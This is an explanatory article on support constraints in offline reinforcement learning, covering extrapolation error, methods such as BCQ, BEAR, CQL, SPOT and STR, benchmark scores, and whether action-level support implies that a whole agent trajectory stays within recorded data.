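# Support constraints from offline reinforcement learning as a safety criterion for agent trajectories

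## What is the support of a dataset, and why does offline reinforcement learning stay inside it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns only from a fixed record of what some earlier agent or person did and what followed. Offline methods typically restrict the agent to actions in the record, or close to them, because the record gives little basis for estimating where other actions lead. The actions that have a real presence in the data make up its support, and a rule that keeps the agent among them is a support constraint.

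The idea could also be used to check whether an agent's whole run stays where there is evidence about what happens. How useful this check would be depends on exactly what support means and on the problem that led researchers to constrain agents.

### States, actions and values

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a hall, down a ramp, to a shelf. The state is the situation the robot is in, an action is what it does there, and a reward is a number that follows each action. Driving from the hall to the ramp uses a little power and has a reward of −1. Taking the ramp slowly delivers the parcel, for a reward of +10, while taking it fast tips the robot over, for a reward of −50. Both actions end the run. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon H is the number of steps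 in it, which is two here.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as a product:

p_π(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The environment fixes d₀, the probability of each starting state, and T, the probability of each next state. Only the factors π(aₜ|sₜ) depend on the agent.

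To choose well, the agent needs to know what an action is worth in the long run. The value function Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting by the policy from then on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ per step. Q-learning, the best-known way of finding the values of the best policy, repeats the Bellman update, which moves the estimate for one step toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

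Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

With γ = 0.9 and correct values at the ramp (10 for slow, −50 for fast), the value of driving out of the hall is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The update computes one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping. When there are too many states to list, a neural network estimates the values, and training moves its output toward the right-hand side of the update.

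### A fixed record and its support

In offline reinforcement learning, called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers, the agent has only a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behavior policy is the rule, or mix of rules, that produced the data, and it is often not known explicitly. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where letting a half-trained policy choose treatments for patients is unacceptable, but hospitals have long records of what doctors did.

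Offline reinforcement learning tries to outperform the behavior policy that generated the dataset. Unlike an agent that only copies recorded actions, it therefore has to estimate what would have happened under different ones. The dataset may lack the evidence for such an estimate. Its support is the set of state-action pairs for which it has that evidence.

The support of the behavior policy in a state s is the set of actions to which the policy gives positive probability there. This strict definition is of little practical use because a behavior policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions, as many robotics experiments do, gives every action some positive density, so its support excludes nothing. Researchers therefore use a threshold ε. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the supported actions in a state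 as those with π_β(a|s) > ε, where π_β is the behavior policy. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same threshold to define which policies are admissible. A policy is admissible if it gives zero probability to every action whose probability under the behavior policy is below ε. Actions outside this thresholded support are out-of-distribution. The condition restricts which actions the agent may take but not how often it takes them, so a supported action that the behavior policy chose one time in twenty can become the new policy's only choice.

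The same question applies to actions in a given state, to states, and to state-action pairs, and the answers can differ. Suppose the robot's log holds 10,000 transitions and ε is 0.01 throughout.

| In the log | Action, given the state | State | State-action pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp, taken slowly (3 transitions; the robot never did anything else there) | 1.0: supported | 0.0003: unsupported | 0.0003: unsupported |
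| Dry ramp, taken fast (no transitions; the robot was on the dry ramp 5,000 times) | 0: unsupported | 0.5: supported | 0: unsupported |

A state-action pair's frequency is the state's frequency times the action's probability in that state, so a pair can never be more common than its state. A check on actions alone would accept the slow descent of the wet ramp, even though three transitions are little evidence about wet ramps.

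Offline reinforcement learning has mostly used the support of actions given the state, and Levine and colleagues explain why. During training, the Bellman update evaluates the value function only at states from the dataset, so unfamiliar states cause problems only later, when the finished policy runs and reaches them. But unfamiliar actions enter the update itself, through the choice of a′.

All of these sets depend on a distribution that the agent knows only through a sample. To apply the threshold, a method has to estimate π_β. Mao and colleagues describe this as hard for real data, which have many dimensions and often mix several distinct behaviors. Some methods avoid the estimate by using only the exact actions in the dataset, so they never consider an action that lies between two recorded ones.

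### How one unseen action spoils the estimates

Extrapolation error is the error in an action's estimated value that comes from having too little data near that action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the problem and gave its standard account in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

In the robot example, the operators were careful, so the log contains only slow descents. To update the value of driving out of the hall, the algorithm needs the value of the best action at the ramp, and "fast" is one of the candidates even though the log has no example of it there. The network still returns a value for "fast", based on what it learned elsewhere. If fast driving earned high rewards on the flat, that value might be 30. The maximum over actions is then 30 instead of 10, and the target for the hall becomes −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26, when the true value is 8. The estimate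 is wrong even if the log contains thousands of drives out of the hall, and adding more would only train the network harder toward 26.

Kumar and colleagues put the spread of error into an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error of the estimate after k rounds of updates, and δₖ(s, a) the error newly made in fitting round k. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over next states. Old errors at the next step come back discounted, and new ones join them. For the robot, even a perfect fit (δ = 0) leaves room for an error of 0.9 × 80 = 72 in the hall, because the estimate for "fast" is off by 80. The actual error is 18. The inequality gives the worst case, and training never directly reduces the error on actions that the data lack.

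Value estimates for unseen actions may be too low as often as too high. But taking the maximum over actions favors the estimates that are too high, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and bootstrapping then carries the overestimation back to earlier steps.

An agent that can still act can correct its overestimates. If it overrates the fast descent, it tries it, tips over, and receives the −50, which lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help such an agent by drawing it to places it knows little about. An offline agent can't try the action while it learns, so its estimate stays too high.

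Fujimoto and colleagues list other causes of poor estimates besides missing data. If the environment is random, a few transitions from a state-action pair give a distorted picture of where it leads, so the estimate can be poor even for an action that appears in the log. This is another reason to define support by a threshold rather than by mere presence in the data. The training loss also weights each pair by its frequency in the data, so the network may fit poorly on the pairs that the new policy selects most often.

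The failure can also occur without neural networks. The same paper gives a small example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁, where the only reward is 1 for choosing a₁ in s₀. The dataset holds the two transitions of the optimal cycle, which takes a₁ in s₀ and then a₀ in s₁ to return to s₀. An older method that averages over similar recorded states has only one example of each action, so it assigns each action the same value in both states. That value is 1/(1 − γ²) for a₁ and γ/(1 − γ²) for a₀, or about 5.3 and 4.7 when γ = 0.9. The method therefore picks a₁ in both states and never returns from s₁ to s₀, even though its data contained only optimal behavior.

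### The experiments on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the problem affects DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) in practice. DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous actions, trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. In each of three set-ups, one DDPG agent produced the data and another learned from it, acting in the environment only for evaluation.

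For the *final buffer* batch, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions to cover many states and actions. The second agent then learned from the complete log. For the *imitation* batch, a fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded a million transitions. For the *concurrent* batch, the two agents trained at the same time. The first acted with mild noise, and both learned from the same growing log of its experience.

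The second agent did much worse than the first in all three. With the expert's data, it soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Its estimates were also unstable and its performance poor with the final buffer, despite that buffer's broad coverage. The concurrent result is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet there was a large gap in every trial. The agents had different starting weights, and only the first acted to collect data. When the first agent wrongly preferred an action, it took that action and the result entered the data, whereas the second agent's mistaken preferences added nothing to it.

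*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reproduced the concurrent failure on 57 Atari games with a different algorithm, so the failure is probably not specific to DDPG or Hopper. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. When the passive agent received its update targets from the active agent's network, it stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games. So bootstrapping amplifies the error but, contrary to the usual account, is not its source. A correct value for the hall would not help the robot, because at the ramp it would still compare 30 with 10 and drive fast. The passive agent improved greatly once 10–20% of its training data came from its own actions, and an even mixture closed the gap.

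### Why more data may not help

Collecting more data of the same kind does not always correct an agent's value estimates. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative while its estimated values grew enormous, and larger datasets did not fix the discrepancy. Levine and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment, describe returns that first rise and then fall sharply during training. This resembles overfitting, but overfitting should ease as the dataset grows, and this problem did not. A larger expert log may contain no new kinds of mistakes. Data from a random policy caused much less degradation in Kumar and colleagues' tests, since no action is out-of-distribution when all are equally likely.

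More data can work when they are also more varied. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, logged the entire training history of agents on 60 Atari games, from early, poor policies to late, good ones. Each training run produced about 50 million transitions. A standard algorithm, QR-DQN, learned from these logs without any constraint and beat the fully trained original agent on 45 of the 60 games. In tests on five of the games, training on a random 10% of the data roughly matched the original agent, but performance collapsed with 1%.

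Agarwal and colleagues also reran a version of the final-buffer test. TD3, a successor to DDPG, learned offline from a DDPG agent's log and clearly outperformed the agent that had produced it. The final-buffer failure is therefore partly due to DDPG itself, which makes it weaker evidence than it first seemed. The imitation result is better supported, because Kumar and colleagues found that unconstrained TD3 performed poorly on near-optimal data, which contain no examples of what goes wrong.

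### What the constraint is for

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in an environment without randomness, a dataset gives the exact value of a policy, whatever the reward function, if and only if the policy visits only state-action pairs in the dataset. With randomness, getting the exact value may take infinitely many samples. Their algorithm BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) applies the idea to neural networks. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes regularizing toward data-supported actions as the usual remedy. However, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which limited, controlled steps beyond the dataset improved results.

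The constraint is meant to keep value estimates accurate, not to prevent harm. Safety is one motive for offline learning, since an agent that learns from a log runs no dangerous trials while it learns, but that benefit comes from the fixed dataset and would exist without any constraint. The theorem holds for every reward function, including one that rewards damage. If the warehouse log had contained a thousand fast descents, each ending with the robot on its side, driving fast would have been well inside the support.

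## How do BCQ, CQL and behavior-regularized policies hold actions to the data?

An offline method can limit which actions the policy may choose, penalize the policy for departing from recorded behavior, or lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Policies trained with these different approaches can choose different actions even when the data is the same.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with three aisles, and each choice ends the run. In the log, it took the "common" aisle 90% of the time, the "rare" aisle 10% of the time and the "unseen" aisle never. The estimated values of these actions are 1, 2 and 10, respectively. The first two estimates are correct, but the third is pure extrapolation error.

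The rare action is the best one that the log has evidence for. A policy under a support constraint with a threshold ε of 0.01 takes it, because the constraint removes the unseen action and the policy picks the higher-valued of the other two. Unconstrained Q-learning would take the unseen action. Behavioral cloning, which imitates the log, would take the common action 90% of the time.

### BCQ: choosing among generated actions

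When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a method can't list every action above the threshold. BCQ instead generates some likely actions and chooses among them. Fujimoto and colleagues presented it in 2019 as the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control that could learn from arbitrary fixed data.

BCQ trains a generative model G on the recorded state-action pairs. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that learns to turn a state and some random noise into an action like those recorded in similar states. In state s, it generates n candidate actions. Another network, ξ, then shifts each candidate by at most Φ toward a higher estimated value, which gives access to nearby actions without a huge number of samples. The policy takes the shifted candidate with the highest value:

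π(s) = argmax over aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ, Φ) of Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ, Φ)), with a₁, …, aₙ ~ G(s)

The settings n and Φ determine how far BCQ departs from imitation. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes whatever the generative model produces, which is behavioral cloning. As n goes to infinity and Φ grows to cover the full range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning.

At the junction there is nothing to shift, so only the number of candidates, n, matters. With ten candidates, the rare action is among them 65% of the time, and BCQ then takes it. If a slight error in the generative model gives the unseen action a probability of 0.001, that action appears among ten candidates about 1% of the time, but among a thousand candidates 63% of the time. So n roughly sets how probable an action must be under the model for BCQ to consider it.

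BCQ also trains two Q-networks instead of one. Both learn from the same target, which gives most of the weight to the lower of their two estimates:

r + γ · max over i of [w · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − w) · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates for candidate aᵢ in the next state, and w is the weight on the lower one. The two networks' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so the target is lower for actions that lead to unfamiliar states. This weighting is the only part of BCQ that accounts for where an action leads.

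Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on their final-buffer, concurrent and imitation tests, in which DDPG had failed. They added a test with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. With the same settings throughout, BCQ was the only algorithm to match or outperform the policy that collected the data in all four tests. Its value estimates also stayed stable. The only algorithm to beat it on any test was behavioral cloning, on the clean expert data, where imitation is hard to improve on.

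### BEAR and the case for matching support

BCQ did less well with data from weaker policies. When Kumar and colleagues trained it on a million transitions from a partly trained policy, its scores were often close to those of behavioral cloning, and it failed with data from a random policy.

"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" argues that BCQ in effect keeps the new policy close to the behavior policy's probabilities, when the new policy only needs to choose from the same set of actions. If the behavior policy is nearly uniform, a policy that has to match it will also act nearly at random, even if the data show clearly which actions work. A support constraint would let the new policy take the best of those actions every time.

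Kumar and colleagues describe the choice of constraint as a trade-off. A larger set of permitted policies is more likely to include a good one, but some of the policies in it will take actions whose estimated values are unreliable. Raising ε shrinks the set. They illustrated the trade-off on a small grid where the goal was in the bottom-left corner but the behavior policy usually went to the bottom right. Unconstrained updates spread large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. Estimating values only for the behavior policy kept the errors small but led to a poor route. A support constraint confined most of the error to the rarely visited squares, with little loss in route quality.

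Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), needed a constraint that it could compute from samples. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between recorded actions x and the policy's actions y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

The function k measures how similar two actions are. BEAR raises the policy's estimated value while keeping the average MMD over recorded states below 0.05.

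MMD compares whole distributions, but Kumar and colleagues used it to match only the support because of an empirical result. In simulations with few samples, the MMD between a policy and the data was close to the MMD between that policy and a uniform distribution over the data's support. They therefore used only four or five samples at a time.

BEAR outperformed BCQ by a wide margin on data from the partly trained policy, and it was the only method in the comparison that learned from both random and near-optimal data. Replacing MMD with a KL penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, gave worse results on medium-quality data, even after tuning.

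The argument for matching support has held up better than BEAR's method of doing it. Later work cast doubt on whether BEAR enforces support. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) estimated how probable the actions of several trained policies were under the behavior policy. BEAR's policies took many improbable actions and performed poorly.

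### Penalizing departures from recorded behavior

Behavior regularization sets no boundary around the permitted actions. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the behavior policy, usually based on the KL divergence. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities, in units called nats. BRAC (behavior-regularized actor-critic), a 2019 method, is the standard example. In each state, a KL-regularized policy maximizes

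E[Q(s, a)] − α · E[log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s)]

with both averages over the policy's own actions. The temperature α is the cost of one nat of divergence. The solution has a simple form:

π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the recorded probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with estimated value.

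At the junction with α = 1, the common action gets a weight of 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45, the rare one 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and the unseen one 0 × e¹⁰ = 0. The policy therefore avoids the unseen action and its spurious 10, but it takes the common action 77% of the time and the rare one, which is better, only 23%. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this limitation is general. If the KL divergence is at most δ in every state, the policy's expected return can exceed the behavior policy's by at most a constant times √δ.

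Giving the unseen action zero probability depends on knowing the behavior policy exactly. In practice, a method estimates that policy from the data. If the estimate gives the unseen action a probability of 0.001 and the rare one 0.099, the unseen action's share before normalization becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22, against 2.45 for the common action and 0.73 for the rare one. The policy then takes the unseen action 87% of the time. A threshold of 0.01 would still have excluded that action.

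Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. With the correct probabilities, a temperature of 0.15 would raise the rare action's share to 99%. With the faulty model, the same temperature makes the policy take the unseen action almost every time. A temperature of 2 cuts the unseen action's share to 8% but gives the rare one only 14%.

Such errors are likely because the model learns only from recorded actions. Training raises the probability of those actions but includes no examples of how low the probability of a missing action should be. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* by adding random noise to recorded actions until they were clearly outside the data. A CVAE often failed to give the altered actions a suitably low probability. On two Walker2d datasets, a policy that relied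 on the CVAE scored much lower than one that relied on a simple Gaussian model.

The Gaussian isn't always better, however. Wu and colleagues found that it hurt performance on datasets that mix several kinds of behavior, which a single bell curve fits badly. Mao and colleagues saw almost no difference between the two models in most of their tests.

How badly a faulty behavior model affects the policy also depends on the training method. BRAC draws actions from its own policy and scores them with the behavior model, so the model's errors fully affect training. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) arrives at the same formula by imitating recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with an action's advantage, meaning its value minus the state's average value. An action missing from the log gets no weight in that imitation, whatever probability a behavior model would give it. But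 if AWAC's policy network shifts probability toward an unseen action, its Bellman updates can still use a wrong value for that action.

### CQL: lowering values without limiting the policy

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with both the constraint on the policy and the behavior model. Their method, CQL, changes how the agent learns its values. The most common version minimizes

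κ · E_s[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_{a~π_β} Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

over states and actions from the dataset. The last term is the usual fit to y, the target of the Bellman update. The sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing its logarithm pushes down whichever values are highest. The term with the minus sign pushes the values of recorded actions back up. The weight κ sets the strength of both.

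At the junction, the unseen action's spurious value of 10 accounts for 99.95% of the sum of exponentials, so the penalty at first pushes down almost entirely on that value. The log contains no reward for the unseen action to counteract this push, so if the agent stores each value separately in a table, the value keeps falling without limit.

The other two values settle at levels that depend on κ. With κ = 0.1, the common action ends at 1.06 and the rare one at 1.49, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value chooses correctly. With κ = 1, they end at 1.20 and 0.23, and the agent picks the common action instead. The penalty lowers the rare action's value more because fewer data points support it.

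CQL's loss doesn't forbid any action. The agent can take whichever action has the highest learned value, and because a neural network shares its weights across actions, training may not lower the value of every unseen action far enough.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "conservative" suggests. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for a large enough κ,

Σₐ π(a|s) · Q̂(s, a) ≤ V^π(s)

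at every recorded state. Here Q̂ is the learned value, π is the policy whose actions the loss pushes down, and V^π(s) is the true value of following π from s. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions. Single values can still be too high, as the common action's 1.20 is at κ = 1, when its true value is 1.

In that case, the policy whose values the loss pushes down takes the common action 72% of the time and the rare one 28%. Its average learned value is 0.93, below the true value of 1.28. But a policy that always took the common action would have a learned value of 1.20 and a true value of 1, so the bound would fail for it. The proof for the full algorithm therefore requires the policy to stay close to the one whose values the loss pushes down. It also assumes that every action has a positive probability in the data at recorded states.

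Without the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions, the bound holds for each state-action pair separately, but the estimates are lower than necessary. With more data, either bound holds with a smaller κ.

CQL resembles behavior regularization, though this isn't obvious from its loss. Kumar and colleagues show that it amounts to maximizing return in a model built from the data, minus a penalty proportional to Σₐ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1). This sum is 9 for a policy that always takes the rare action, 0.11 for one that always takes the common action, and infinite for any policy that uses the unseen action.

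On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, CQL did best where earlier methods had struggled. A random policy scores about 0 on D4RL and an expert about 100. On Hopper data that mixed random and expert behavior, CQL scored 110.5, against 10.1 for BEAR and at most 11.1 for BRAC. On data from a single policy, the differences were usually small. When Kumar and colleagues compared learned values with actual returns on three tasks, CQL's estimates were below the actual returns on all three, whereas BEAR tended to overestimate.

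### Constraining density directly: SPOT and STR

Wu and colleagues returned to the definition of support. Their method, SPOT (supported policy optimization), begins with a strict rule that the policy's action must have a behavior probability above ε in every state. As a rule for each state would mean an enormous number of constraints, SPOT requires only that the average of log π_β over the recorded states is above log ε. In training, this becomes a penalty, and the policy maximizes

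Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log π_β(π(s)|s)

where π(s) is the action it takes and a CVAE estimates π_β.

The average constraint is much weaker than the strict rule. Suppose there are ten equally common states and ε is 0.01. A policy that chooses actions with probability 0.9 under the behavior policy in nine of the states can choose one with probability 10⁻¹⁹ in the tenth and still satisfy the average constraint.

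The penalty also favors more common actions among those well inside the support. If the behavior model's probabilities at the junction are correct, SPOT takes the rare action only if λ is below about 0.46. If the model instead gives the unseen action a probability of 0.001, no λ makes SPOT choose the rare action, because any λ small enough to favor it over the common one is too small to rule out the unseen one.

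STR (supported trust region optimization), from Mao and colleagues, relies on the fact that the KL solution multiplies each old probability by a positive number, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. AWAC always starts from the behavior policy, which limits how far it can move from that policy. STR starts there once, then bases each small update on the previous policy. At the junction with a temperature of 1, the rare action's probability rises from 10% to 23% after one update, 94% after five and more than 99.9% after ten, while the unseen action's probability stays at zero.

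When the policy is a neural network, small errors could push it out of the support and build up over many updates. STR therefore trains only on recorded actions, each weighted by π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. This pulls the policy back toward the data, although the trained network can still produce actions between the recorded ones.

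If the values are exact, STR improves at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support. If they are approximate, the proof bounds how much worse each update can make the policy. When Mao and colleagues trained each step to convergence, STR improved almost steadily, while AWAC had sharp drops on some datasets.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the preference for common actions. They built a grid task in which the behavior policy took the best action less and less often as it neared the goal, and collected a million steps of data from that policy. BRAC learned to take the best action less often near the goal too. SPOT chose the best action while it was still fairly common, but closer to the goal it switched to a worse action that was more probable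 under the behavior policy.

Their method, OSC (only support constraint), gives the same bonus λ to every action above the threshold and none to the rest. At the junction it takes the rare action if λ is more than 8, the gap between the spurious 10 and the rare action's 2. With a smaller λ it takes the unseen action. The sharp cut-off also makes OSC sensitive to errors near the threshold. If the behavior model gave the unseen action a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.001, OSC would give it the full bonus. Gao and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a diffusion model, a more flexible kind of generative model, and found that OSC did poorly on many datasets when it used a CVAE instead.

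Han and colleagues' 2026 method, ACPO (automatic constraint policy optimization), makes the type of constraint adjustable. Its ideal policy is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) · π_β(a|s)^(λ/α)

When λ equals α, the formula gives the KL-regularized policy. When λ is much larger, the recorded probabilities dominate and the policy is close to cloning. When λ is 0, those probabilities drop out, leaving only a support constraint. For the two recorded actions at the junction, with α = 1, the rare action's share is 73% at λ = 0, 23% at λ = 1 and 3% at λ = 2. ACPO excludes the unseen action by training the policy only on recorded actions, since the formula at λ = 0 doesn't itself exclude it.

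ACPO raises λ when the average log-probability of the policy's actions falls below a target and lowers it otherwise. In the experiments, λ typically rose early in training, when value estimates were poor, and later declined. Like SPOT, ACPO averages the constraint over states, so high-probability actions in some states can offset a violation in another.

*PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) combines STR's policy update with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded actions. IQL replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to values above it than to those below. At the junction, the 0.9 expectile of the recorded values is 1.5 and the 0.99 expectile is 1.92. The expectile approaches the best recorded value of 2 as its level rises, and the spurious 10 is never used. IQL needs a fixed expectile level, whereas PIQL sets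 the level from the overlap between the learned and behavior policies.

### How the methods score

The table below gives total D4RL scores on nine locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal in a maze, and it has to join parts of different recorded routes to get there. Entries marked v0 use an older version of the AntMaze data and aren't comparable with the rest.

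| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ (2019) | 602.0 | 142.8 (v0) |
| CQL (2020) | 698.5 | 218.0 |
| SPOT (2022) | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| STR (2023) | 789.2 | 430.2 |
| OSC (2025) | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ACPO (2026) | 802.7 | 432.0 |
| PIQL (2026) | 738.9 | 500.0 (v0) |

The newer methods score much higher than BCQ and CQL, but their order is uncertain. CQL's AntMaze total is 218.0 in Wu and colleagues' paper and 317.4 in the ACPO paper. AWAC's locomotion total is 451 in the IQL paper, a figure Wu and colleagues reuse, and 659 in Mao and colleagues' paper. Both differences are larger than the locomotion gaps among the five newest methods. Wu and colleagues also chose SPOT's λ by running trained policies in the environment, which would often be impossible where offline learning is most useful.

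NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with tasks from industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, has less data and adds delays and outside disturbances. The recorded data score a total of 426.2 over its seven tasks. CQL scored below that, at 396.7, while PIQL reached 471.9 and ACPO 512.2. On the SafetyHalfCheetah task, no method in either paper matched the recorded data's score.

All of these methods constrain actions in recorded states or adjust their estimated values. None directly limits which states the policy reaches or how often it visits them.

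| Method | What it constrains | Per action or over visits | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Support, through generated candidates | Per action, with lower values for actions that lead to unfamiliar states | Hard, relative to the generative model |
| BEAR | Support in intention, distribution in form | Per action, averaged over recorded states | Soft |
| BRAC and other KL penalties | Probabilities | Per action, averaged over recorded states | Soft |
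| CQL | Values | Per action; in theory equivalent to a penalty averaged over visits in a model built from the data | Soft |
| SPOT | Support, with a preference for common actions | Per action, averaged over recorded states | Soft |
| STR | Support | Per action | Hard with exact probabilities, approximate with neural networks |
| OSC | Support only | Per action | Soft, with a sharp boundary |
| ACPO | Anything from support to probabilities | Per action, averaged over recorded states | Soft, with automatic adjustment |
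| PIQL | Support, with values learned only from recorded actions | Per action | Hard with exact probabilities, approximate with neural networks |

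## When do supported actions add up to a supported trajectory?

A support constraint checks each action against the state in which the agent takes it. A run can pass that check at every step and still do something that no recorded run did.

Suppose an office agent has a log of 1,000 two-step runs. In 500 of them, it read a confidential file and then saved an internal note. In the other 500, it read a public brochure and then sent an email outside the company. The agent had different assignments in the two sets of runs, but the log omits the assignments. The recorded state is only what is on the screen, which is the same menu after the agent reads either document.

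A new agent learns from this log by behavioral cloning. It reads the confidential file half the time, and at the menu it sends the outside email half the time. A quarter of its runs therefore do both, which none of the 1,000 recorded runs did.

### Four definitions of trajectory support

Whether the log supports such a run depends on the definition of support. Let d_π(s, a) be the visitation distribution of a policy π, the share of its steps on which it is in state s and takes action a. Let d_β(s, a) be the same share in the data.

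| Criterion | Requirement | Reading the file, then sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| Action support | Every action has a probability above ε in its state | Met: 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Pair support | Every state-action pair makes up more than ε of the data | Met: 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Bounded visitation ratio | d_π(s, a) ≤ C · d_β(s, a) for every pair | Met with C = 1 by the cloned agent, and with C = 2 by an agent that always does both |
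| Sequence support | The whole sequence has a positive probability in the data, or one above a threshold | Not met: 0 |

The visitation ratio describes a policy, because a single run has no frequencies to compare. The other criteria can apply to one run. With their thresholds at zero, sequence support is the strictest, because if a sequence occurs in the data, so do all its pairs, and if a pair occurs, so does its action. The reverse can fail, as in the office log.

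The reverse does hold when a single memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, produced the data. The probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, so a possible run made of actions with positive probability also has positive probability and is in the support. The office log doesn't meet this condition because its choices depended on an unrecorded assignment, which linked the two actions in a way that the states don't show. Even for a memoryless policy, the argument establishes only strict support in the true distribution. The run's probability may still fall below a threshold set above zero, and a finite log may not contain the run.

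### When recorded actions keep a run inside the data

Fujimoto and colleagues gave conditions under which checking actions is enough for a finite log. They call a log, or batch, coherent if every recorded next state either ends the run or starts another recorded transition. Logs of complete runs are always coherent.

Suppose the batch is coherent and contains the starting state, and the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the agent takes an action recorded in the starting state, it arrives at the recorded next state. Because the batch is coherent, it also contains an action for that state. The agent can therefore take only recorded actions until the run ends, even if the batch has just one transition for each state-action pair it contains.

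Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning restricted to recorded actions converges to the best policy of this kind, under the usual conditions on step sizes and sampling. Starting from any state in the batch, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data.

The result concerns individual state-action pairs, so it doesn't exclude new sequences of them. The office log is deterministic and coherent, and the run that reads the confidential file and then sends the email satisfies the theorem. The theorem guarantees exact values only for rewards that depend on the current transition alone. A penalty for sending the email after reading the file also depends on an earlier step, which the menu state doesn't record.

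### How a run can leave the data anyway

Random transitions break the argument because a recorded action can have an unrecorded result. Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip on 1% of slow descents, leaving it sideways on the ramp. A log of 50 descents has a 61% chance of containing no slip. A robot that makes 100 descents in one run has a 63% chance of slipping at least once. If the log contains no slip, the robot is then in a state with no recorded actions, even though every action it took was in the log.

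This may not matter much for value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the error at a state-action pair depends on the difference between the real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by the value of what follows, plus the discounted errors at later states. If a normal descent is worth 10 and a slip −50, the true value is 9.4 and the estimate from the log is 10. An error of 0.6 may be tolerable for choosing actions, but a criterion for whole runs has to account for the run that slipped.

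Truncated recordings break coherence. If recording stops after 1,000 steps while the robot is still moving, the last next state has no recorded action, so an agent that copies the run perfectly has nothing to copy when it reaches that state. Sampling individual transitions from a log breaks coherence in more places. If each state occurs only once and a dataset keeps a random 10% of the transitions, about nine in ten of its next states have no recorded action.

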